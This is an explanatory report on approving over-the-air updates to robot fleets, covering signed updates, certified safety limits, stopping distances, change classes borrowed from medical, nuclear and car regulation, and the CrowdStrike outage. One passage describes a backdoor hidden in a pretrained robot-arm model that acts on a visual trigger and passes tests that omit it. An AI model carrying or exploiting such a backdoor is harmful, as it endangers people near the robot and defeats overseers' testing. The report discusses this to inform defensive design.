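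A thief who has an engineer's password doesn't need to write malware, because the vendor's repository already contains genuine, signed policies, and one that is safe behind a fence may be dangerous in an aisle. The signature is valid because the package is genuine. Uptane's comparison of hardware types and release counters would limit the thief to compatible images that are no older than the installed ones. This helps, but the early-lifting policy could still be among them. The log would name the engineer, who did not send the update, so a record that infers approval from the account name would include a judgement that nobody made.

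Two-person release would probably have stopped that thief, who had only one account. It also stops a lone insider and many typing errors, which is reason enough to require it. But suppose two release managers confirm the policy after looking at the same dashboard, which shows only the improved fleet average. If each manager independently overlooks a visible fault one time in five, both will overlook it one time in 25. That improvement applies only to faults they can see. Neither manager has separate figures for the 25 robots with older grippers, so a second or third confirmation would do almost nothing to reveal a problem with those robots.

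A site authorization requires someone to have seen that evidence and made a decision about it. The Update Framework lets a publisher include extra information about a file in the signed metadata, so a vendor could include such a decision with a package. The framework would then verify that nobody had altered the decision, but it wouldn't check whether the decision was a good one.

### How secure are robots in practice?

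Site authorization still depends on access control. If a site manager studies version 12 and permits it, but an intruder can install version 13 that night, the manager's decision protects nobody. The hash and signature connect the version she examined to the version on the robot, and signed reports of installed software, like those in Uptane, let her check whether the two still match. Limiting a role to one site also limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen account. In the hypothetical warehouse fleet, an account that can update only the site with older grippers can reach 25 robots instead of 500.

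The public evidence suggests that some robots fall well short of this. *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, August 2025), drew on 89 studies and catalogued 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences. It scored Agility's Digit at 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU at 48.9% and SoftBank's Pepper at 39.9%.

To get these scores, they rated each attack *i* by its likelihood times its impact, which gives a weight ω. They also estimated how far each defence *j* on a given robot would block each attack, as a fraction ε. The combined protection against an attack, κ, and the robot's score are

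κ_*i* = 1 − ∏_*j* (1 − ε_*ij*)

score = 100 × Σ ω_*i* κ_*i* / Σ ω_*i*

with both sums running over the attacks that apply to that robot. The first formula assumes that defences fail independently. Under it, ten defences that each block a quarter of an attack give a combined protection of 94%, which is far too generous if all ten depend on the same password. The ratings also come from public datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario, so a manufacturer that publishes little may score badly for that reason alone. Surve and colleagues give margins of about three or four points, but those come from varying their own estimates at random by up to 25%. They would not reveal a defence that exists on paper and fails on the robot.

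Surve and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a definitive ranking of dissimilar robots, because a simpler machine can score higher just by lacking vulnerable parts. The scores also cover everything from false laser readings to hidden voice commands, so Digit's 79.5% is little evidence of how secure its updates are.

The survey finds that manufacturers inconsistently deploy defences such as signed code and secure over-the-air delivery. It also claims that humanoids mostly use unsigned firmware and weak update channels. The experiment it cites beside that claim involved an industrial robot's handheld controller, so it is poor evidence of how common the problem is among humanoids. The survey reports no known major public cyberattack on a humanoid at the time.

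A month later, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a security assessment of Unitree's G1, reported critical vulnerabilities alongside some sophisticated protections. Research on humanoid robot cybersecurity is also fairly limited. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety, while cybersecurity received less attention.

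Some attacks would get past even a well-protected update channel. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in a pretrained model that controlled a robot arm. The arm worked normally until a trigger came into view, then made movements the attacker had chosen. A vendor that unknowingly built its policy on such a model would sign the result in good faith, and tests that didn't include the trigger would find nothing wrong.

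## Do fixed safety limits make approval of each update unnecessary?

A speed limiter outside the learned policy would slow that backdoored arm even if nobody had found the trigger. An independent safety function, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, works whatever the policy commands. If certified functions limit a robot's speed, force, workspace and distance from people, a vendor can argue that nobody needs to approve each update, because the policy can change freely within those limits.

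The argument is strong, mainly because testing a policy is a slow way to learn about rare injuries. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, told Alliancy that letting a robot interpret people's intentions would take about 10,000 hours of operating evidence per behaviour. Even if nobody were hurt in that time, the evidence would rule out only injury rates above about 3 in 10,000 hours, by the 3/*n* rule. Engineers routinely build safety functions that fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, and those functions keep working whenever the weights change. A laser scanner may well add more safety than a manager reading test results for the fifteenth policy of the year.

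The argument needs three premises:

1. The limits cover every serious hazard that the policy could create at the site.
2. The limits do not depend on the update.
3. Stopping the robot is safe.

If all three hold, a person who authorizes the limits for a site has in effect authorized every policy that runs inside them.

### How the functions work and how engineers rate them

A typical safety function has a sensor, a logic unit and a way to stop the motors. For example, a laser scanner detects a leg two metres away, and a safety controller compares that distance with a limit and brakes the arm if the leg is too close. The policy plays no part in this. According to Alliancy, Digit similarly has a separate, isolated computer that can stop the robot. Digit must keep its hands below its pelvis near a person, and if a bug, fault or attack makes the main controller break that rule, the isolated computer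 stops the robot.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application, which includes the robot and its tools, workpieces, task program and surroundings. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2025 version of Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 version. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, the functions in Part 2 include a protective stop, which must halt the hazardous movements that the protective devices guard against, and a reduced-speed function, which must hold the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less.

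Another standard, ISO 13849, rates how reliably a safety function works. It assigns a performance level from a to e, based on the architecture, the expected life of the components, how many of its own faults the system detects, and whether one cause could disable both channels of a duplicated circuit. Level d, the default for protective stops and reduced speed, corresponds to between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million, where a dangerous failure means the function would not work if someone needed it. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* says the new edition requires at least level d with a fault-tolerant architecture, or an equivalent under a related standard, one version of which requires fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

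These numbers are very good for one robot and respectable for a fleet. Five hundred robots running 20 hours a day accumulate 3.65 million hours a year, so a function that only just met KEBA's figure would fail dangerously between one and two times a year across the fleet. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury would also require a person to be in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

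The rating does not cover whether the engineer chose the right limit, so a scanner can work perfectly for twenty years with its protective distance set too short.

### A worked separation distance

Robots can work near people without a fence if they slow down or stop as someone approaches, which ISO 10218 calls speed and separation monitoring. The robot has to stop before the person reaches it. If the person walks at speed *v*_h, the robot approaches at *v*_r, the system takes *t*_r to react and the robot takes *t*_s to stop, the minimum distance is

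*S* = *v*_h (*t*_r + *t*_s) + *v*_r *t*_r + *d*_s + *m*

where *d*_s is how far the robot travels while braking, and *m* is a margin for measurement errors and for a hand reaching ahead of the body. Safety engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Suppose the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.4 seconds, and the margin is 0.3 metres:

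*S* = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 metres

Suppose an update teaches the robot to carry heavier cartons with its arm stretched out, and the stopping time rises to 0.6 seconds, which increases the required distance to 1.82 metres. The scanner still triggers at its set distance of 1.4 metres, so a person walking straight at the arm reaches it while it is still moving at about 0.1 m/s. That may be harmless if the arm holds a carton, but it may injure them if the arm holds a blade.

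An engineer can prevent this by using the longest stopping time that any permitted load and reach could produce. The limit then holds for any policy, but the robot must stop for people further away and gets less work done.

### Hazards outside the limits

The first premise is the hardest to establish. In the introduction to Part 2 of the standard, ISO (2025) concedes that nobody can list all the significant hazards of robot applications, because there are so many kinds of application. It contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. A robot could carry either at 250 millimetres per second. If an update teaches a robot that handles tissues to pick up hot bolts too, it may add a risk of burns without changing any speed or force reading.

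Dropped loads are a more ordinary example. A carton that falls from a height of 1.5 metres lands at about 5.4 m/s, more than twenty times the reduced-speed limit, without the robot breaking any rule. China's first national standards for humanoids, due to take effect in April 2027, treat speed and grasping separately. They include a suggested maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people and call for a success rate of at least 90% when grasping rigid objects with one arm, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A robot could meet both figures and still fail to grasp one rigid object in ten.

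Force limits have a similar gap. Some robots may touch people as long as the contact is gentle. According to IBF Solutions, the standard limits both force and pressure, and pressure matters most for sharp edges. If a robot pushes with 100 newtons through 10 square centimetres of padding, the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre. If a new policy makes it grip a metal part with a corner facing outwards, the same force on half a square centimetre produces 200 newtons per square centimetre. A safety function that measures only force would allow both.

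Vendors can turn some of these hazards into limits. A robot that might block a fire exit can have a forbidden zone around the door, and one that might drop things can have a maximum lifting height near people. But someone has to think of the hazard first, and the update itself may create it. ISO holds that only an application can be validated as collaborative, so its 2025 text does not use the term "collaborative robot". ISO counts the task program as part of the application, so a learned policy that replaces the program probably counts too. Updating that policy would then change part of what the integrator (the company that fitted the robot to the site) validated.

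### Limits that an update can change

The second premise holds well for a scanner wired to its own controller, as long as nobody changes the settings. Those settings include the payload and the tool's position, and a vendor may deliver them over the air with other updates. An update that changes a safety setting changes the limit itself, so the argument for allowing updates within the limits without approval doesn't apply to it.

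The premise is much weaker when the protection is itself learned, as with failure detectors that depend on a policy's internal features. Zhou and colleagues discuss one such monitor, SAFE. Its calibration can bound the rate of false alarms on successful attempts, provided new attempts resemble the ones used for calibration, but it does not guarantee that the monitor detects failures or that intervening is safe. After an update, engineers need to recalibrate the monitor with evidence from the updated system. They may also be tempted to raise the alarm threshold so that the robot stops less often, which Zhou and colleagues warn can conceal declining safety.

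A backup controller, which takes over when a monitor raises an alarm, can also fail if it starts from a state it cannot recover from. Suppose a wheeled robot with a certified speed limit of 1.5 m/s works near the edge of a loading dock. The old policy approaches the edge at 1.0 m/s. The backup brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 metres to stop, and engineers set it to take over 0.4 metres from the edge. A new policy approaches at 1.4 m/s, which is still within the limit, but the backup now needs 0.49 metres and cannot stop the robot in time. The backup itself is unchanged and passed all its tests with the old policy. Zhou and colleagues therefore want detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery to be checked together whenever the policy, monitor or backup changes. Setting the takeover point for the full 1.5 m/s would have avoided this failure, but the worst case is seldom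 this easy to calculate for more complicated movements.

### When stopping is dangerous

A fixed arm can usually lose power, clamp its brakes and stay where it is, but it may still pin someone's hand, or its gripper may open and drop the load. According to IBF Solutions, the new standard calls for a normal stop function, for uses such as the end of a shift, that halts the robot without unintentionally releasing the load. A mobile robot that stops in a doorway may block the way out during a fire, and a protective stop that triggers each time someone approaches will keep it there.

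Cutting a humanoid's power can be the most dangerous option. "It can fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Digit 5, Agility's next model, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5*. Walking at 0.5 m/s, it would have about 16 joules of kinetic energy. A fall that lowered its centre of mass by 0.8 metres would release about 1,000 joules. Its head could land about 1.8 metres from its feet, beyond the 1.4 metres in the worked example, which assumed that a stopped robot does not move.

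Makers are working on safer ways to stop. The German company Neura Robotics told Mint that its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and otherwise collapses onto itself. Digit 5 can move around a person, stop or sit down. But a robot needs power and working legs to sit down. If its walking software is partly learned, as Spot's is, an update to that software can also change the protective response, not just ordinary walking.

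No published international standard settles how balancing robots should stop. According to a notice from BSI, the British standards body, about a proposed new standard, ISO 25785-1, the existing ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO's catalogue lists it at stage 30.20, which means a committee is reviewing a draft. Carole Franklin of the American trade group A3 gave a publication target of about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

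Publication won't fully justify skipping approval of each update either. The draft leaves out dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, and it covers only the robots themselves. A second part, on integrating them into applications, is still to come.

### What Halos and Digit 5 claim

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics in June as a full safety system for robots, with Agility as the first company to adopt parts of it. The hardware includes a "safety island", a small processor with its own power and clock, physically isolated from the chips that run AI models. This supports the second premise well, because a new policy on the main chips should not be able to disturb the logic on the island.

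Another part of Halos, by contrast, relies on a learned model that detects people and vehicles through cameras around a warehouse, according to NVIDIA's technical account. When an automated forklift is inside a trailer and the model detects nobody in the loading area, the isolated processor temporarily mutes the forklift's own safety system so that it can work faster. The protection turns back on if a person enters or a monitor detects that steam or poor lighting has degraded the images. Muting may be a sensible way to handle forklifts that mistake trailer walls for obstacles, but the isolated processor can act only on the learned model's output. An update to the camera model could therefore change when the forklift's protection is off, even if the forklift receives no new software.

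NVIDIA's Amit Goel told Mint that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often. More communication may reduce needless stops, but it gives engineers more to check before they can call a safety function independent of the policy.

Company announcements about these systems mix finished certificates with planned ones:

| System | What the company claims | What outside bodies have done |
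|---|---|---|
| Halos | A common safety foundation for robots, now in early access | TÜV Rheinland is inspecting the main robot components for "certification readiness"; it has also inspected the trailer-loading concept |
| Digit 5 | "Cooperatively safe" work without fences, with a separate safety controller | Third-party certification is still ahead |
| Digit 4 | First humanoid to pass an independent workplace-safety assessment on a customer's production line | An assessment took place, by Agility's account |

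NVIDIA also runs an accredited inspection laboratory, which will check how Agility integrates the Halos parts before an independent certifier examines the robot. NVIDIA will therefore be inspecting the use of its own products. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, Digit 5 is "expected" to carry the European CE mark, and early access should begin in the first half of 2027. The assessment of Digit 4 provides little evidence about Digit 5, which is heavier and works without barriers.

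A finished certificate looks more like the one Mantis Robotics (2026) announced for its MR-1, a fixed arm that works without a fence. The company names the certifier (SGS Fimko), the standards (ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1) and the performance level (d). Even this certificate covers the arm under Part 1 of ISO 10218, not a particular application, such as carrying hot bolts beside a walkway.

### Which updates can skip site review?

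The argument that fixed limits make approval unnecessary is strongest for a fixed arm that handles harmless objects inside a closed fence. If the fence can contain anything the arm might drop or throw, and the arm can stop anywhere without hurting someone, a new policy changes little besides how well the robot works. Asking a site manager to approve each version would take time and add almost no safety. The vendor should still test the update because maintenance workers enter the fenced area, but locking out the power, rather than the policy's behaviour, should protect them.

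Relying on fixed limits also works fairly well for very weak robots. ISO 10218 now has a Class I for robots that pose no significant hazard by design, and it sets lower requirements for their controls. A policy can't make such a robot stronger, but it could still cause the robot to hand someone a knife.

| Update | Can it skip site review? |
|---|---|
| New grasping policy for a fixed arm in a closed cell with harmless cartons | Yes |
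| The same policy for an arm beside a walkway | No, because a dropped carton can reach people |
| Heavier loads or a longer reach | Only if the limits already assume the worst load and reach, and a dropped load can't reach anyone |
| New kinds of object, tools or working areas | No, unless the site risk assessment already covers them |
| Safety settings, learned person detectors, monitors or backup controllers | No, because the update changes the protection |
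| Balance or walking software for a humanoid near people | No, because stopping safely may depend on it |

The updates that need review still differ greatly in the worst harm they could cause, so they needn't all get the same scrutiny.

An exemption from review must rest on a fact about the site that stays true whatever the new weights do. "Only cartons come down this conveyor" qualifies because a manager can check it and keep it true. "This policy only picks up cartons" does not, because the next version may behave differently. In the hypothetical warehouse fleet, a site that keeps its robots behind a solid fence could install the early-lifting policy without a review, since the only harm would be broken cartons. A site with the same grippers beside a walkway could not, because falling cartons could hit someone even if every robot stayed within its speed limit.

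## Which updates need a person's approval, and how much scrutiny?

The same push can correct a spelling on an operator's screen and shorten a robot's stopping distance, but the two changes don't need equal scrutiny. Permission to push updates doesn't distinguish between them. A vendor can do so by assigning each update a consequence class, a grade based on the worst credible harm it could cause. The class determines who must approve the update and on what evidence.

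Regulators already grade changes to medical devices, nuclear plants and cars in roughly this way. In all three fields, the company making the change classifies it first, and the regulator decides only some cases.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes many medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change can require another application. A manufacturer that retrained an AI model every few months could be applying almost continuously. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and the FDA authorizes them along with the device, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The current guidance dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

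Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists what a plan should contain: the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, a plan for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from two more types of scanner, provided the new version still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that finds 94% can then ship without a new application, but one that finds only 90% can't ship under the plan. The plan also wouldn't cover a version that looks for tumours as well, because the FDA never considered that use. The manufacturer would have to check whether such a change needs a new submission. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding this, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

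The FDA's reviewers make their decision before the new weights exist. A robot vendor does something similar when it lets a service account push any policy that passes its tests, but an engineer may have put those tests together quickly. Under an FDA plan, outside reviewers have examined the tests, the pass marks and the range of permitted changes. The approval is still only as good as those tests, and it covers the device in general, not its use in a particular hospital. A similar plan for robots could replace much of the vendor's release paperwork, but not a site authorization where a customer's layout matters.

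### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a power plant partly on the basis of a safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, the procedures and the evaluations showing that they will work as intended. Operators keep changing equipment and procedures for decades afterwards. Rule 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) determines when they need the NRC's approval first.

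A modification counts as a change if it affects what equipment is designed to do, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that it will work. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change alters the technical specifications, which are binding operating limits in the licence. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following, which condense the rule's eight criteria:

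- make an accident or equipment malfunction that the report already analyses more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of one more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the method of analysis in the report, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same

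If none of these applies, the operator may make the change without asking the NRC. It must write an evaluation explaining why the change didn't need approval, and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. Robot vendors would do well to adopt the written evaluation, because someone then has to give reasons for skipping a review, and an inspector can check them later.

The criterion about methods is also useful, because without it an operator could make a change look safe by switching to a less strict calculation, just as a robot vendor could by dropping wet cartons from its tests. The criteria about likelihood are harder to apply to robots, because few vendors know the injury rate of the current policy, let alone whether an update raises it by more than a minimal amount. A reviewer can more easily judge whether an update creates a new type of accident, such as a burn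 from a robot that has never handled anything hot before.

### Cars in China

In February 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and its market regulator, SAMR, issued a joint notice on vehicle updates. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, a law firm's summary, describes four routes:

| Update | What the manufacturer must do |
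|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File it with the authorities, then proceed |
| Changes those parameters | Obtain a product change permit and file the update first |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Obtain a permit under the vehicle admission rules |
| Fixes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars |

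Before installing an update, the manufacturer must also tell users what it is for, what will change and which functions will be unavailable during installation, and get their confirmation. Drivers can therefore refuse an update, though they are poorly placed to judge braking software.

The parameters now include items on driver assistance, parking and how the car interacts with its driver. This list is easy to check, but retrained weights could make a car brake later without changing any listed item. As CMS describes the rules, such an update to a driver-assistance system might need only a filing. According to 42HOW's *MIIT requires OTA filing management, auto companies can no longer act arbitrarily*, MIIT's earlier scheme of April 2022 depended partly on whether an update changed safety-related technical performance. That test would be more likely to catch the braking change, but someone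 would have to measure the performance first.

Regulators don't examine every update in depth because there are so many. By the end of 2024, manufacturers had reported 4,047 update campaigns to SAMR, covering 486 million vehicle updates, according to Huanqiu's *两部门发文加强智能网联汽车产品准入和召回管理* (2025). That averages about 120,000 vehicles per campaign.

The authorities have since proposed and adopted further rules. *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* (Ge, 2025) reports that in August 2025 SAMR published draft rules that would bar manufacturers from sending updates without filing them, sending versions they had not thoroughly tested, or using updates to hide defects. The later steps are taken from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial list that its compiler refined with language models. A mandatory standard for vehicle software updates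 took effect in January 2026, but an amendment that month limited it to certain vehicle categories and to types newly applying for approval from July. Since March, Shenzhen has required companies to file updates to automated-driving functions with the authorities. A draft notice of 10 October 2026 on validating safety-relevant software before vehicle approval would require at least 30,000 kilometres of reliability testing.

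### An illustration for robots

No comparable public scheme for robot fleets appears to exist, though vendors may well have internal ones. The four classes below are this report's own illustration, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them. Nobody can estimate an update's worst credible harm precisely, so the classes are based on what the update can affect instead.

| Class | What the update affects | Evidence | Approval |
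|---|---|---|---|
| No motion | Nothing that can alter how a robot moves | Ordinary software tests, and a check that the changed part cannot affect control | The vendor's normal release process |
| Within limits | Behaviour, inside limits that the site has assessed | Tests on every compatible configuration in service, with separate results for each, then a staged rollout | A named reviewer at the vendor; the site authorizes the limits in advance and receives notice |
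| Site assumption | Something the site risk assessment relies on, such as the objects, routes or people nearby | The same tests, a revised risk assessment and supervised trials at the site | Site authorization for this update |
| Safety function | A protective function, its settings or something it depends on | All of the above that apply, plus renewed validation of the protection, such as measured stopping distances | Site authorization, plus approval by a safety specialist who did not develop the change |

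An update belongs in the within-limits class only if the limits, such as a solid fence, hold whatever the new policy does. If a risk assessment accepts a walkway beside the robot because the robot rarely drops items, a new grasping policy belongs in the site-assumption class, because it could make drops more frequent.

The class can therefore differ from site to site for the same file, as five examples show:

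| Update | Class in the usual case | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard text | No motion | The text is a safety instruction to workers, or the policy reads it as a prompt |
| Grasping policy | Within limits, for harmless cartons behind a solid fence | A dropped load could reach someone |
| Higher walking speed | Site assumption | The assessment already assumed the new speed, or the update raises the protective speed limit itself |
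| New task near people | Site assumption | The assessment already covers the task, or the task needs a change to the protection |
| Changed stop threshold | Safety function | Nothing, even if the change looks cautious |

The walking-speed example depends heavily on what the risk assessment assumed. A wheeled robot that brakes evenly at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 centimetres to stop from 0.5 m/s and 32 centimetres from 0.8 m/s, plus the distance it travels during its reaction time. If an engineer set the scanner for the longer distance, the faster speed is within the assessed limits for stopping. Someone still has to check whether the faster robot tips over on the ramp. For a humanoid, the change may also affect how the robot balances when it stops, which would put the change in the safety-function class.

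A new task may need no new weights. For example, an operator could type "take the knives to the packing table" into a system that has handled only towels. The robot's files would barely change, but the people at the packing table would face a new hazard.

Even a cautious change, such as adjusting a stop threshold so that the robot stops further away, can cause problems. The robot may stop in a doorway that people need to keep clear, or stop so often that workers look for ways to disable the scanner. A specialist should therefore review cautious changes too, but can probably approve them quickly.

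Vendors also bundle changes. If a release contains new dashboard text and a new stop threshold, the whole bundle takes the higher class, because the robot installs both. A vendor that wants the text out sooner can ship it separately.

### CrowdStrike's July 2024 failure

In a well-documented case from software operations, CrowdStrike, an American security company, graded updates by the kind of file they were. The company runs a program called the Falcon sensor on its customers' computers, and it sent out full sensor releases cautiously. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes automated and manual tests, then use inside the company, then release to early adopters, and then general release. Customers could run the latest version or stay one or two versions behind.

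A second kind of update, called Rapid Response Content, defined the patterns of activity the sensor looked for. CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data rather than code. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the company released two new pieces of this content, and Windows computers that received them crashed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the template for this content, which defined 21 input fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier content had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matched anything, so the sensor never read the missing value. One of the July items required a specific match there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crash the operating system. An automated validator had approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs.

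The two documents strongly suggest, but do not state, that rapid content was exempt from the staging and version choices that covered sensor releases. The preliminary review describes those controls only for sensor releases, and lists a staggered rollout and greater customer control among the changes still to come for rapid content. The root-cause report concludes that rapid content should have a staged rollout, and that CrowdStrike has since added one. Customers who stayed a version behind still received the faulty file if their sensor was version 7.11 or later.

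CrowdStrike was confident because the template had passed a stress test in March and four earlier pieces of content had worked in service. But none of them had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that a file using it would work. A robot vendor could make the same mistake when it first changes a setting that has been zero in every earlier release.

The case is good evidence that an update should not be exempted just because it is "only configuration". It is weaker evidence that staging protects against injuries. A crash shows up on the first few computers within minutes, so even a small first group would probably have revealed this fault. But a policy that injures someone once in 100,000 attempts would pass through the same stages unnoticed.

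### File size, version numbers and unclear cases

An update's file size indicates how long the download will take, but is almost no guide to the harm the update could do. A stop threshold may take up only four bytes, yet changing it could make a robot stop too late. A policy with three billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up six gigabytes, but retraining it may change only how a robot behind a fence stacks boxes.

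Version numbers are little better. Many developers number releases so that 3.0 means the software may not work with older versions and 2.4.1 means a small repair, but the developer picks the number, often before anyone has tested the release on a robot. The number can also stay the same while behaviour changes. CrowdStrike's faulty content update changed what its sensor did without changing the sensor's version number. A robot may likewise still report "policy 12" after its prompt or calibration has changed.

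Some updates will not fit clearly into a class. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that an update belongs in the higher of two classes. The extra review costs *C*, and if the update does belong there, the review prevents an expected loss of *L*. The higher class is the better choice when

*p* > *C* / *L*

If a half-day site review costs $2,000 and would prevent an expected loss of $100,000, the threshold is 2%. A reviewer who is 90% sure that the lower class is right should still choose the higher one, because the remaining 10% chance is above the threshold. These figures are invented, and putting a price on an injury is uncomfortable. But the threshold stays low whenever an injury is much worse than a delay.

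Putting unclear cases in the higher class also gives vendors a reason to find out what an update does. Vendors want to ship, and if unclear cases went into the lower class, they could get an easier review by describing the update vaguely. The nuclear rule similarly requires approval if even one of the eight criteria is met.

Cautious reviewers might put every update in the top class and then skim them all. To prevent this, reviewers should be able to move an update to a lower class when the evidence supports it, and they should record their reasons. For example, if a vendor shows that a new calibration file affects only a camera used for stock counts, reviewers can move the update to the no-motion class, and their written reasons will make similar updates easier to judge.

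### Small changes that add up

Suppose a site allows updates to raise a robot's average speed near people by up to 5% without a new site review. The robot starts at 0.50 m/s, and each monthly update uses the full allowance. After a year its speed is

0.50 × 1.05¹² ≈ 0.90 m/s

Its kinetic energy has more than tripled, yet every update passed.

The nuclear rule deals with part of this problem by requiring operators to evaluate each new change as if the safety analysis report already included earlier changes made under the rule. This helps an operator notice, for example, that a new pump setting conflicts with a valve change made last year. But a baseline that moves with each change could also let small increases add up, because each "minimal" increase is measured from the last one. By contrast, an operator needs approval to exceed or alter the limits on the barriers around radioactive material,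 however small the step.

A robot vendor can compare each candidate both with the current version, to find sudden changes, and with the version that the site last reviewed in full, to find slow ones. With a 10% cap on the total change, the second monthly update would go to the site, because two 5% rises compound to 10.25%. The cap works only for quantities that someone measures, such as speed, gripping force, drop rate and distance from people. A fresh review at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year, gives the site a chance to notice other changes.

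### Urgent security patches

Delaying a security patch can be dangerous too. Suppose a flaw lets attackers move a robot's arm, and a full review of the fix takes two days. If the chance of an attack is 0.2% a day, the risk from waiting is about 0.4%. Waiting is then safer if an unreviewed patch has a 1% chance of introducing an equally dangerous fault. But if attackers are already breaking into similar robots and the daily chance is 5%, the risk from waiting is nearly 10%, and the patch should go out at once.

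A third choice is often to disconnect the robots from the network or take them out of service while someone reviews the patch. This costs money, but it may be the safest option for a fixed arm that can stop anywhere. It is less attractive for a robot holding a load or delivering medicines on a hospital ward.

An emergency route should shorten the review without removing it. Break-glass access lets staff push a patch, but someone still has to authorize it to run. A named person on call can do this for the affected sites, using the evidence available, for perhaps 72 hours. If nobody completes the normal review by then, the robots return to a safe configuration that the site approved in advance. The package should contain only the fix, because new weights or features would add behaviour that nobody has time to test.

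Companies also need to keep routine updates out of the emergency channel. CrowdStrike designed its rapid content to respond to new threats "at operational speed", which is a good reason to have a fast channel. But it describes the July release as part of regular operations, meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. Nothing in either of its accounts suggests that taking a few hours to stage the release would have done serious harm.

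### Rollback as an update

Rollbacks should need approval too, although people tend to treat them as a return to safety, because the building or the robot may have changed since the old policy last ran. Suppose a site approved version 11 in March and version 12 in June, then moved a packing table closer to the robot in July. If version 12 starts dropping cartons in August, going back to version 11 installs a policy that nobody has assessed with the table in its new position.

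A partial rollback can create a new configuration. If version 12 came with a new hand calibration and the vendor restores only the old weights, the robot runs a combination that may never have been tested in a laboratory. A rollback can also remove a protection. If, after a near miss, version 12 lowered the robot's speed near a doorway, returning to version 11 restores the old speed.

The vendor and the site can settle most questions about rollback in advance. When the site authorizes an update, it can also authorize a complete fallback configuration and list the changes that would void that approval, such as a new tool, a new layout or a different safety setting. If none of these changes has occurred, operators can roll back within minutes. Otherwise, stopping the robot may be better than restoring the old version.

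Reversing an update quickly may not fix the machines it has already disabled. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty content after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not restart those that had crashed. The company did not report about 99% of its Windows sensors back online until 29 July, ten days later. In its preliminary review, it listed rollback testing for this content among its planned improvements.

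### Robots that keep learning on site

Approving every version becomes impractical when a robot's policy changes all day, as in AgiBot's research loop. If a similar system made a new version every ten minutes, an eight-hour shift would produce 48 versions, and reviewing each for half an hour would take 24 hours.

The simplest solution is to separate learning from release. The robots collect data and the vendor trains continuously, but the policy running on the robots stays fixed until a batch of improvements goes through the normal approval classes, say once a month. The fleet improves more slowly, but that seems acceptable for most work near people. Waiting a month for robots to fold shirts slightly faster, for example, does no harm.

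Where a site needs faster adaptation, it could approve a plan like the FDA's. The plan would state what may change, which data the system may learn from, which tests each version must pass before it moves a robot, and what makes learning stop. For example, a robot might adjust its grip force by up to 5% from a tested value, with software outside the learned policy enforcing that range. A person can understand and test both ends of the range. A plan that lets all of a policy's weights change is much harder to justify, because even a small change to them can have a large effect in a scene the tests missed.

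Unrestricted learning is best suited to places where any policy the robot might learn would fall in the within-limits class, such as a closed cell where a fixed arm handles harmless cartons. Even there, the site should freeze learning before maintenance workers bring in new tools or change the fence. Outside such cells, a learning system shouldn't be able to change a site assumption or a safety function by itself, and a version that might do so should wait for a person's approval.

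Learning separately at each site also reduces the evidence behind every version. If the hypothetical vendor's 40 sites each train their own policy, a month of work without problems at one site no longer tests the policy at another. A site with five robots would then have data from only those five to estimate how often its policy drops something.

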